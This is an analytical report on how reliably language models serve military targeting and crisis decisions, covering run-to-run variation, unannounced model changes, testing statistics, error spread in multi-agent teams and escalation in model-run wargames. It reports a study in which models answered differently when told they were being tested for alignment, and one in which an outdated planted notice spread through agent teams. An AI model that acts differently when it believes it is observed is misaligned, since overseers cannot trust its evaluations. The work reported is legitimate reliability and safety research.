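The order of addition changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and their chips divide up the sums differently depending on the batch's size. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, argued that this is often why answers vary at temperature zero. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch size, but users can't control which batch their request joins. An analyst might get one answer at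 3 a.m. and another at noon, when more people are using the server. The content of the other users' requests makes no difference, according to *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026).

Batching rarely changes any particular token. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's choices when it handled requests singly and in batches of 32. Only 62 of 32,640 choices (0.19 percent) changed, and in every case the two most likely tokens had been nearly tied. But at that rate, a 300-token answer has about a 43 percent chance of containing at least one change, if the changes are independent. One change can then alter the rest of the answer. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but soon after one token differed,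 the rest diverged.

Different wording can still lead to the same conclusion, so Yuan and colleagues also measured accuracy. They ran fairly small models at temperature zero with 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Across the 12 setups, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on a set of competition math problems and about 1 point on a larger, easier set. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to ordinary work, because the competition has only 30 problems and a few changed answers move the score a lot.

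### The price of repeatable answers

He and colleagues proposed rewriting the chips' routines so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. This works but is slow. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, all 11 had to use the slower routines, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second.

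Other methods add less overhead. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text at full speed, then recheck it in fixed-size blocks and redo any part that doesn't match. More than half of their requests had nothing to redo. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch size fixed and doesn't change the chips' routines, which made answers 5.4 to 6.9 percent slower. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a vendor's own system, reports a slowdown of about 1.8 percent. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty eliminated the changes in their small model's output by using more precise arithmetic, which roughly doubled the memory and computing needed.

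A military that runs a model on its own computers can therefore probably get repeatable answers. One that rents a model on a supplier's servers depends on the supplier to offer them. Checking that the answers are repeatable takes some care, because testing texts of only one length can miss the problem. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching had no effect on texts of 512 tokens but affected more than half of the calculations for some batches of 384-token texts.

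### Varying advice in a crisis

The variation can affect the substance of military advice. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) describes a test of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in an invented crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. The researchers asked each model 20 times what the American president should do, and repeated the exercise 20 times.

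They scored each pair of answers from 0, for identical texts, to about 1, for unrelated ones. To learn what the scores meant, they first compared ordinary texts with altered versions. Swapping in synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. All five models' answers to the crisis differed by far more than synonyms or rearranged sentences could explain. In one pair, GPT-4 first advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now, and the second time advised spending $200 million to speed up automated defenses for the naval task force.

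Lowering the temperature made the answers more consistent, but they still differed in substance at 0.2. Shrivastava and colleagues then set the temperature to zero and reworded the question in 20 ways without changing its meaning. Most models' answers varied about as much as they had at 0.2. Two officers will rarely phrase a question identically, so setting the temperature to zero will not by itself give a headquarters consistent advice.

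It is hard to say how serious this inconsistency is, because Shrivastava and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and two experienced advisers might disagree just as much. A crisis also has several reasonable responses, unlike a question with one correct answer, such as whether a building is a clinic. The models answered more consistently when asked about a specific incident, which suggests that their answers vary less on narrow tasks.

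The models in that study are now old. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose among fixed responses to a crisis, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. It answered every question five times at temperature 1, with the options in a new order each time.

A model's five answers all agreed on 43 percent of the escalation questions, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. At least four agreed on 67 percent, so a single differing answer explains a good part of the disagreement. More worryingly, on 24 percent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A commander who asked only once could not know that the next answer might switch between a nuclear and a non-nuclear option.

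### Newer models on office work and coding

There seem to be no public tests of how consistently the newest models do targeting work, but there are some for other kinds of work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, five times each on 100 programming tasks. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. They chose the tasks for their difficulty, so this figure reflects inability as well as inconsistency.

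*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) separates the two better. In two rounds of 555 tasks in business software, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 480 each time, but 15 tasks that succeeded in the first round failed in the second, and another 15 went from failure to success. Over three rounds, the model completed an average of 85.5 percent of the tasks per round, but only 78.2 percent of them in all three. The lower figure is the relevant one for a headquarters that needs a task to work whenever someone asks.

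*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that models operating other software usually called the same tools in the same order, with an average consistency score of 0.87, but were less consistent in what they entered into those tools (0.69). The varying entries had no significant effect on whether the models completed the study's tasks. Such variation could matter more when an officer asks for recently confirmed air defense sites, because the model could open the right database every time and still filter on the wrong date in some runs.

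### What can change without notice

Testers can measure the pattern of a model's random variation, but an unannounced version change can replace that pattern. Things other than the model can also change. The examples below are invented.

| What changes | Example | Would the model's name reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that training sets | The supplier retrains the model to write shorter summaries | Only if the supplier gives the new version a new name |
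| Hidden instructions, which software adds to each question | The integrator adds "mention only confirmed facts" | No |
| Filters | A filter for violent content removes a report of wounded children | No |
| Routing between models | At busy times, software sends easy-looking questions to a smaller model | Not if users see one name for both |
| Retrieved documents | A database starts returning the newest record first, and the older one mentioned the clinic | No |
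| Chips and server software | New chips round numbers differently | No |

The effect of hidden instructions on a model's answers may be the easiest to underestimate. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 current models how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to start a war under various conditions. Half of the time, a sentence before the question told the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values. With this sentence, the average answer fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 when it was included.

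The sentence was unusually direct and the scenarios were bare outlines, so the effect won't be the same size with a target folder. But an integrator can add or remove a sentence in a minute, and the analyst's screen would look the same. Chupilkin also notes that suppliers can change a commercial model without notice, which is a problem for researchers as well as militaries.

In the best-known study of such changes, from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. They reported that the June version was much worse at recognizing prime numbers and at writing code that ran without editing. Other computer scientists objected that the model's behavior had changed, not its ability. For example, the June version added formatting marks around its code that made a test fail even when the code was sound.

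The objection is fair, but a change in formatting could still cause problems at a headquarters, however able the model is. If a mapping program is built to read a bare grid reference and the model starts adding formatting around it, the program may reject or misread the reference. There seems to be no public record of an unannounced change causing an error in a targeting system, but outsiders would be unlikely to hear of one, and staff might attribute the error to an ordinary mistake.

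### The Pentagon replaces Claude

The largest known change of models in a military system was public. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic, which makes Claude, a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump gave federal agencies about six months to stop using Anthropic's products. A federal judge ruled against the Pentagon in August, but an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

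By then, Claude was part of Maven, the targeting platform. On September 10, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In early October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in an article that Prensa Libre also published as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

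The BBC's sources gave a later date than Michael did for at least some military work. The Taiwanese report *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) says they told the BBC that staff were still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran. Both accounts could be true if this use was outside Maven, in the remaining 10 percent. The public statements don't show which model summarized a particular report that August, so anyone trying to find out would need the system's own records. A former defense official told the BBC that such models are not plug and play and that removing one after integration is painful.

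Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. There seems to be no public account of what those tests measured or what result a model needed to pass. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok, xAI's model, "way faster", but these comments don't address accuracy.

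The department did disclose a clearance for the versions of ChatGPT and Grok that it added to GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work. The clearance, Impact Level 5, covers systems that store and process sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). It concerns data security, so a model could have it and still often give wrong answers.

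The Pentagon may have tested the new models thoroughly in secret. It had some time to do so, and because the change was public, reviewers at least knew they had to learn how a new model behaves. Michael also makes a good argument for using several models when he says that relying on a single supplier was a mistake. But each model needs its own tests, and Michael said the leading model changes every month, or perhaps every week.

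### How many tests are enough?

If a model makes a serious error, such as leaving the patients out of a clinic's summary, in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no serious errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if 3,000 trials produce no serious errors, testers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. With 1,000 nominations a day, that could still mean one serious error a day.

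If an expert takes 20 minutes to compare each summary with the original reports, 3,000 trials take 1,000 hours, or five weeks for a team of five. A team that gets a new version every four weeks will never catch up. Testing three models takes 15 weeks per round. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials, or almost a year of the team's time.

The test is also hard to pass. A model that averages one serious error in 2,000 cases, half the rate the standard allows, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. If the testers allow one error, they need about 4,740 trials to support the same claim.

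All of this assumes that the trials are independent. A model's answers to the same scenario tend to resemble one another, so Jensen and colleagues treated each scenario as a single unit in their statistics. If testers run 300 folders ten times each and the correlation between runs of the same folder is 0.5, their 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 545 independent trials, enough to show only that the rate is below about 1 in 180. If the model always gives the same answer to the same folder, nine of the ten runs add no information, and the testers have 300 trials.

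The folders must also resemble the ones the model will process in use. Testing the model on three thousand folders from a desert war gives little evidence of how often it would misread reports from a crowded port.

Checking whether a new version behaves differently from the old one takes much less work. Testers can run both on the same 3,000 folders and read only those where the results differ in substance. If 5 percent differ, they have 150 folders to read, which takes 50 hours. This comparison shows whether the model has become worse, but it misses every error that both versions make, so it can't show whether the old version was good enough.

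Repeatable answers let this kind of check detect smaller changes. Suppose a headquarters asks its model the same 100 questions every night, using the same saved documents. If about five answers normally differ from the previous night's, staff will notice a change only if it affects many more than five. If the answers are fully repeatable, a single difference shows that something has changed, even if nobody announced it.

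### Repeatable and wrong

A system can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. The error in the Patriot battery at Dhahran was repeatable because its clock drifted by the same amount every hour. In the nuclear scenarios, Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and chose to use nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9 percent of its answers.

Consistency is still some evidence of accuracy. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro was right on 86.5 percent of the tasks it approached consistently and 41.2 percent of those it approached inconsistently. The pattern broke down on hard tasks, where models gave wrong answers in 52 of the 61 cases they handled consistently. Disagreement between runs is therefore a useful reason to check an answer, but it is risky to skip the check when runs agree, particularly if the case is difficult.

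Temperature zero can even hide a useful warning. If a model assigns a probability of 51 percent to "headquarters" and 49 percent to "clinic", it will write "headquarters" almost every time at temperature zero. At temperature 1, an analyst who asks five times will probably see both words and recheck the drone footage.

Freezing a version, so that the supplier can't change it, has a similar limitation. It gives testers time to finish, and what reviewers have learned about the model stays useful. But a model that drops the last item from long messages will go on dropping it. If the supplier corrects that fault, the correction will usually come in a new version with other changes, and the headquarters would have to test that version from the beginning. A frozen model's knowledge also ages, so it may not recognize a vehicle that the enemy introduced last month.

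## Tests of several models working together

Even a model that is no longer updated may get its input from another model. One model might read the intelligence reports, a second draft the target folder and a third check the draft, so the other two would receive the first model's mistakes as if they were correct information. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that such interactions can make familiar failures more or less common and create new ones. Experiments in which models pass work to one another, or play opposing states, come closest to testing interactive complexity directly.

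### How an error spreads through a team

Researchers call each member of such a team an agent, meaning a model with its own role, instructions and often tools. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, identified 14 types of failure in 150 recorded runs, then applied this list to more than 1,600 runs of seven agent systems. The types fall into three groups: flaws in system design, misunderstandings between agents, and weak checking of results. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an example of weak checking, in which the later stages of a chain gave a confident probability without verifying that the earlier stages had found any real evidence. Cemri and colleagues used older models such as GPT-4o, so their counts don't reliably indicate how often current systems fail.

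Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single error through six popular frameworks for connecting agents. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, then counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent did, even in some teams with a reviewer. The error spread one agent at a time in a chain, but where a central agent handed out the work, it reached all the others as soon as the central agent accepted it.

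How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In the two frameworks with a central agent, an error that started with that agent reached the whole team. When it started with a worker, the infection rate was only 9.7 percent in one framework and 15.9 percent in the other. In a headquarters, a summarizing model that every desk uses would occupy the central position.

Xie and colleagues also fitted a model of how the error spreads. If each neighbor that relies on the error has a chance *β* of passing it on in a given round, an agent with *k* such neighbors picks it up with probability 1 − (1 − *β*)^*k*. For teams in which all agents see one another's messages, they estimated *β* at 0.37. An agent with one misinformed neighbor therefore has a 37 percent chance of picking up the error in a round, and an agent with three has a 75 percent chance. The formula includes three mentions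 as three separate chances even if all of them come from the same notice. It fitted the observed spread well, which suggests that the agents treated repeated mentions in much the same way.

The outdated notice was part of the first agent's instructions, which models are trained to follow. It was therefore more like an outdated order from headquarters than a mistaken report from the field, and a human staff might also have obeyed it.

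Errors can also shrink as they pass along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which each model revised the answers of those before it. They scored the claims in each answer from 0 (fully supported by a set of reference facts) to 1 (not supported at all). In chains of three models, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, perhaps because the later models also removed some true statements.

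These results are compatible with the spread of the outdated notice. A later model can remove a claim that has no support, but an outdated notice appears to support the claim. The error about the old road in the convoy case was of this kind, because the convoy had originally planned to use that road.

### Recovering from the first mistake

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and try again. They compared 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer with 500 that ended with the right one:

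| Problem during the debate | Ended right | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Sticking to a wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |

Part of the difference in the last row follows almost by definition, since a team that drops a wrong framing is more likely to end up right. The first two rows are more informative because they show that teams that succeeded made about as many mistakes of reasoning and evidence as teams that failed, so the two groups differed mostly in whether they recovered.

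Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and the larger teams more often suppressed a minority that had the correct answer. Giving agents access to documents helped far more, cutting the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6 to 36.4 percent. Human reviewers also gain more from the original reports than from a second reader. However, several of the models were small, and stronger ones may be better at defending a correct answer.

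A checker at the center of the team can help too. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using the same computing budget for each. They report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately, but only 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator that checked the work. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The final results differed much less. Single agents failed 53 percent of the tasks, teams with a coordinator 54 percent and separate workers 63 percent. The separate workers' errors went unchecked, but they can't have spread from one worker to another, because the workers never exchanged messages.

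A coordinator is therefore useful when a worker makes a mistake, but dangerous when the coordinator is misinformed, as in the tests with the outdated notice. The type of task also matters. Teams with a coordinator did 81 percent better than single agents at financial analysis, where members could research separate topics at the same time. In a planning game where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Much of a decision chain is also sequential, so splitting it among several models may add hand-offs without adding much ability.

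Failures in a team of models can be hard to notice and trace. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators who knew such systems well read complete records of failed runs and independently picked the step that caused each failure. Their agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. They settled their differences by discussion, but an accident investigator working alone might well blame a different step than a colleague would.

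Errors would probably spread in a similar way in a headquarters, which also passes text from step to step. The rates would probably be different, because none of the teams in these tests handled target folders or worked alongside experienced analysts who could phone the unit that had sent a report.

### Is a second model a real check?

A headquarters might try to catch one model's mistakes by asking a different model, but this works only if the two tend to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 percent and 13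 percent.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so buying from two suppliers does not guarantee independent answers. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

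The 60 percent leaves out every question that only one of the two models got wrong, so it does not show how often a second model repeats the first one's mistakes. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a building is a clinic, two wrong models always agree. A headquarters needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. Suppose, in the illustrative chain, that a second model checks the day's 20 wrong nominations. If it misses 2 percent of them, independently of the first model, one gets through every two or three days. If it shares 30 percent of the first model's mistakes, about six get through every day. Both percentages are invented, and a headquarters would have to measure the real rate on its own folders.

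*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a vote can add little. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so in about nine out of ten cases where the vote was wrong, some model had the correct answer. Disagreement between models, like disagreement between one model's runs, is therefore mainly a reason for a person to check. But one of the 15 models will often dissent when the majority is right, and a reviewer has to spend time on those cases too.

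*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. In some cases the models agreed on a "wrong" answer because the question was flawed, so measured correlations between models' errors are probably somewhat too high. But these correlations leave out common-mode failures such as a false database entry, which would mislead even unrelated models.

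### Model-run states in a crisis

In a crisis simulation, models respond to opponents instead of colleagues. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had one model at a time play all eight invented states for 14 one-day turns. Each state chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Another model then summarized the consequences, and all eight states received the summary before their next move. This made each state's output part of the others' input, which is one of Perrow's feedback loops.

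Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. In a scenario that began without conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score jumped by more than 50 percent in a single turn, with no predictable pattern. Military strength rose steadily under all five models, which the researchers read as a sign of an arms race.

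The arms-race reading may be right, but the experiment can't establish it. In an arms race, each side arms because the other does. A model that tended to choose military spending whatever its neighbors did would produce the same rise. To separate the two, researchers could compare a state whose opponents follow a fixed script with one whose opponents react. Rivera and colleagues mainly compared models and starting scenarios instead. All eight states also ran on the same model and so shared its tendencies, though the work on correlated errors suggests that rival states with different models might share some of them too.

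Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B, and tried changes that any user could make. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent, from 6.37 to 3.33. Telling the model to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut the score by 57 percent, to 2.76. Adding a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 percent. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

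Escalation in this simulation depended heavily on settings, which weakens any claim that it is built into language models. But the results don't support such a broad conclusion about policy. Elbaum and Panter ran each setting ten times on a single model, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the states achieved their goals, so a state that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. Even under the best instruction, escalation continued and reached 6.5 on the last day, more than twice that setting's average for the whole game.

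The biggest problem with the test is that it gave a calming instruction to all eight states at once, when a military can rewrite only its own model's instructions. A more realistic test would give the instruction to just one state. The others might respond with restraint, or they might take advantage of the calmer state.

Drinkall ran 90 simulations with three somewhat newer models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and scored how much civilian harm they tolerated when choosing targets. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test of a single decision would have missed this increase. The increase could come from feedback or from the models responding to a worsening crisis.

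More recently, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put frontier models in simulated nuclear crises and found that they reasoned in sophisticated ways. Better reasoning should reduce crude misreadings of an opponent, but the models would still react to each other's moves, and a model that studies those moves closely might react more strongly. The paper also cites James Johnson's argument that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signaling on which nuclear stability depends. That concern is partly about tight coupling, which better reasoning alone would not fix.

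Simulated states are much more tightly coupled than real ones. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that actions in their simulation take effect immediately. A real government needs days or weeks to move a brigade, and its staff can object, stall or call a radar site, as NORAD's staff did in 1979. These simulations therefore probably exaggerate how quickly two governments would provoke each other. They may be a better guide to two automated systems that respond to each other within seconds without human intervention.

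### The missing comparison

These studies compare teams of models with single models, with other teams, or with the same models under different settings. None compares a general-purpose model with purpose-built software in the same chain, so they can't show whether the model makes system accidents more likely. Kim, Gu and colleagues come closest in method, because they kept the tasks, tools and computing budget the same and changed only how the agents were organized, but all of their agents were language models.

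Researchers could apply the same method to a decision chain. They would keep the databases, reviewers and deadlines fixed, and run the chain once with a language model writing summaries and once with forms and fixed database queries. They would plant the same faults in both versions, such as an outdated route or a missing report of patients, then count how many reached approval and how many returned to a reviewer as apparent confirmation from a second source. If 10 percent of the faults reached approval in one version and 20 percent in the other, researchers would need about 200 independent faults in each version for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Repeating both versions with an hour's pause between steps would show whether slack helps one more than the other.

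A fair comparison between the language model and the purpose-built system would be hard to make. The purpose-built system takes its input through a form, so someone has to retype a sergeant's rambling message to fit it, and on a busy morning that may not happen. The researchers would have to count the messages that never entered the purpose-built system as well as those that the language model got wrong.

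## Fielded systems: one language model connecting many military systems

The Maven Smart System, the American targeting platform, combines purpose-built software with language models. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video automatically. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, which specializes in combining data from different sources, became the main contractor. The fullest public account, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

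### Inside Maven

In 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted communications, troop records and supply status, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

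In Maven, computer-vision software puts a yellow box around each possible target. An officer can then select a target, compare nearby aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result, all in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

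None of this requires a language model. Maven uses language models for other jobs, and CSIS describes three tools that rely on them. Threads answers questions about documents a user uploads. Agent Studio provides assistants that can use the organization's data and software. Logic lets people who can't program build functions that run on a language model. A former Maven technology chief said the models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and find patterns in thousands of computer-vision detections.

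*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, with Claude added, commanders could ask for a list of radar stations or missile batteries ranked by importance. After a strike, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. This is one of Perrow's feedback loops, because the results of one round of strikes shape the next. If a damage report lists a destroyed decoy as a destroyed launcher, the real launcher may drop off the target list.

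Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). On October 1 the Marine Corps extended access to authorized staff at every level. Training has had trouble keeping up. The official who leads the Army's training plan says "Maven's use is being fielded so fast" that courses have to follow as quickly as possible (U.S. Army, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). Maven's use is also spreading to supply chains, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026).

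NATO's deputy commander at Norfolk told Rozouvan, in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*, that NATO is adopting Maven across the alliance. Other countries have comparable tools, though less is public about the role of language models in them. Ukraine's Delta puts reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on a shared map. Israel's Lavender reportedly scored people as possible militants, a single task of the kind purpose-built software does. Chinese military researchers have adapted Llama, a language model that anyone can download, for intelligence work, but connecting a published prototype to a command system would take much more work.

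### GenAI.mil and targeting agents

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for using commercial language models on unclassified work, had over 1.2 million users in May (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). By then the department had trained a little over 30,000 of them, or about one in forty. By July the portal had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

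Some agents on GenAI.mil, which isn't a targeting system, give guidance on the law of armed conflict. An officer could ask one whether trucks carrying fuel are a lawful target, then repeat the answer in a classified planning meeting. The officer would then link two systems that have no electronic connection to each other.

By May, the portal had more than 60,000 agents. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official said that tracking how every agent in the department performs is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. Spending one hour checking each of the 60,000 agents would occupy about 33 people for a year, which the Pentagon could easily staff. But repeating the check every month to account for changes in the underlying models would take about 400 people.

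The Pentagon is also bringing agents into targeting. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announces a tool whose agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously, according to the announcement, but it does choose which options a commander sees.

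Generating options faster need not tighten the coupling if staff spend the time saved on checking. Stanley testified that the Pentagon's AI and data platforms cut targeting timelines from days to seconds, and that synchronizing targeting in the Middle East went from weeks to hours. The two claims may describe different steps, but neither shows how much time reviewers had.

The steps after a person approves a target can be very fast. In *Special Report*, Palantir representatives told Rozouvan that the company's platform can then connect the sensor to the weapon. In their example, it sends a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to release the missile. The pilot could still refuse, but would probably know less about the target than anyone earlier in the chain.

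### Ten connectors, ninety paths

Engineers usually join two systems by specifying an interface, which lists the fields one system will send, their units and their permitted values. If one system records altitude in feet and the other in meters, someone has to resolve the mismatch before the link will work. This process is slow, which is one reason military systems stayed separate for so long.

A language model lets engineers skip much of that work, because it can read a radar log, an email and a spreadsheet and then write a database query or an order. It becomes an integration layer, which is software that lets previously separate systems exchange information, and nobody has to specify in advance what those systems may exchange.

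Suppose a headquarters connects ten systems through one model. Engineers build ten connectors, but each system can now influence the other nine, which makes 10 × 9 = 90 directed paths, counting the path from the weather service to the fuel planner separately from the path back. Connecting every pair directly would have taken 45 two-way interfaces, and engineers would have had to think about each one. With the model, they may design and test only the half dozen paths they wanted.

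Testing all 90 wouldn't be enough either, because system accidents tend to require a combination of problems. Each system could be disrupted by 36 different pairs of the other nine, which makes 360 cases across all ten.

Ten systems connected through one language model can have at most 90 one-way paths between them. If the model can read all ten but write to only three, there are 27. A conventional data hub with ten connectors can also have 90 paths, so the count alone doesn't make a language model worse. But a language model can pass along a guess, a rumor or an instruction in a sentence, whereas a hub carries only the fields its designers defined.

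The number of paths between Maven's 179 sources isn't public. There would be 31,862 if every source could both send data to and receive it from every other, but a satellite feed mostly just sends. Palantir's ordinary database software probably does much of the connecting, though language models do some of it. CSIS describes a Palantir example in which Maven took in detections from drone sensors and passed them to an agent, which suggested what to do next.

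### One wrong phrase

In a hypothetical case, analysts intercept a call in which the caller says a workshop has been cleared out, meaning that its machine tools have been removed. The intelligence report reads "site evacuated", and a model summarizing forty such reports writes that no civilians are at the workshop.

A planner then asks the same model for courses of action with little risk to civilians. It recommends a large bomb at noon because it treats the building as empty, and the logistics software reserves the bomb. When a reviewer asks that afternoon whether anyone is at the workshop, the staff are inside waiting for the new machines, but the model finds the report, the summary and the plan, which all indicate that the building is empty.

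As in the convoy case, a form might have exposed the error, because someone would have had to enter how many people were on the site and the evidence for that number. The phrase also could not have affected the choice of bomb unless it fit a field in the planning software.

The Marine Corps has ordered units to file situation reports through a new app in Maven, according to DefenseScoop. The app could catch some wrong phrases when units enter them if it asks for specific entries, but if it mostly collects free text, it will deliver those phrases faster.

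### When everyone uses the same model

In February 2026, Claude was the only language model available on the military's classified systems, as Axios reported in *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). A Pentagon official told Fortune (2026) that the department's leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realized how much they depended on one supplier, with no alternative.

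A shared misreading is a common-mode failure that is harder to spot than the loss of a supplier, which everybody notices because the tool stops working. A model that takes "cleared out" to mean "evacuated" may do so for the intelligence staff, the planners and the lawyers, and in several headquarters at once. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that all the combatant commands, the military's regional and specialist headquarters, use Maven.

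The Pentagon has since replaced Claude with models from several companies, but these may well share some mistakes too.

Even a correct common picture can hide disagreements between its sources. Stanley praises Maven as a "single-pane-of-glass" for everyone from troops in the field to the president. In June 1980, officers could reject a false missile warning because the screens at Strategic Air Command did not match the sensor readings at NORAD. A shared screen would need to show such disagreements, but summaries tend to omit them.

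### Indirect routes into nuclear decisions

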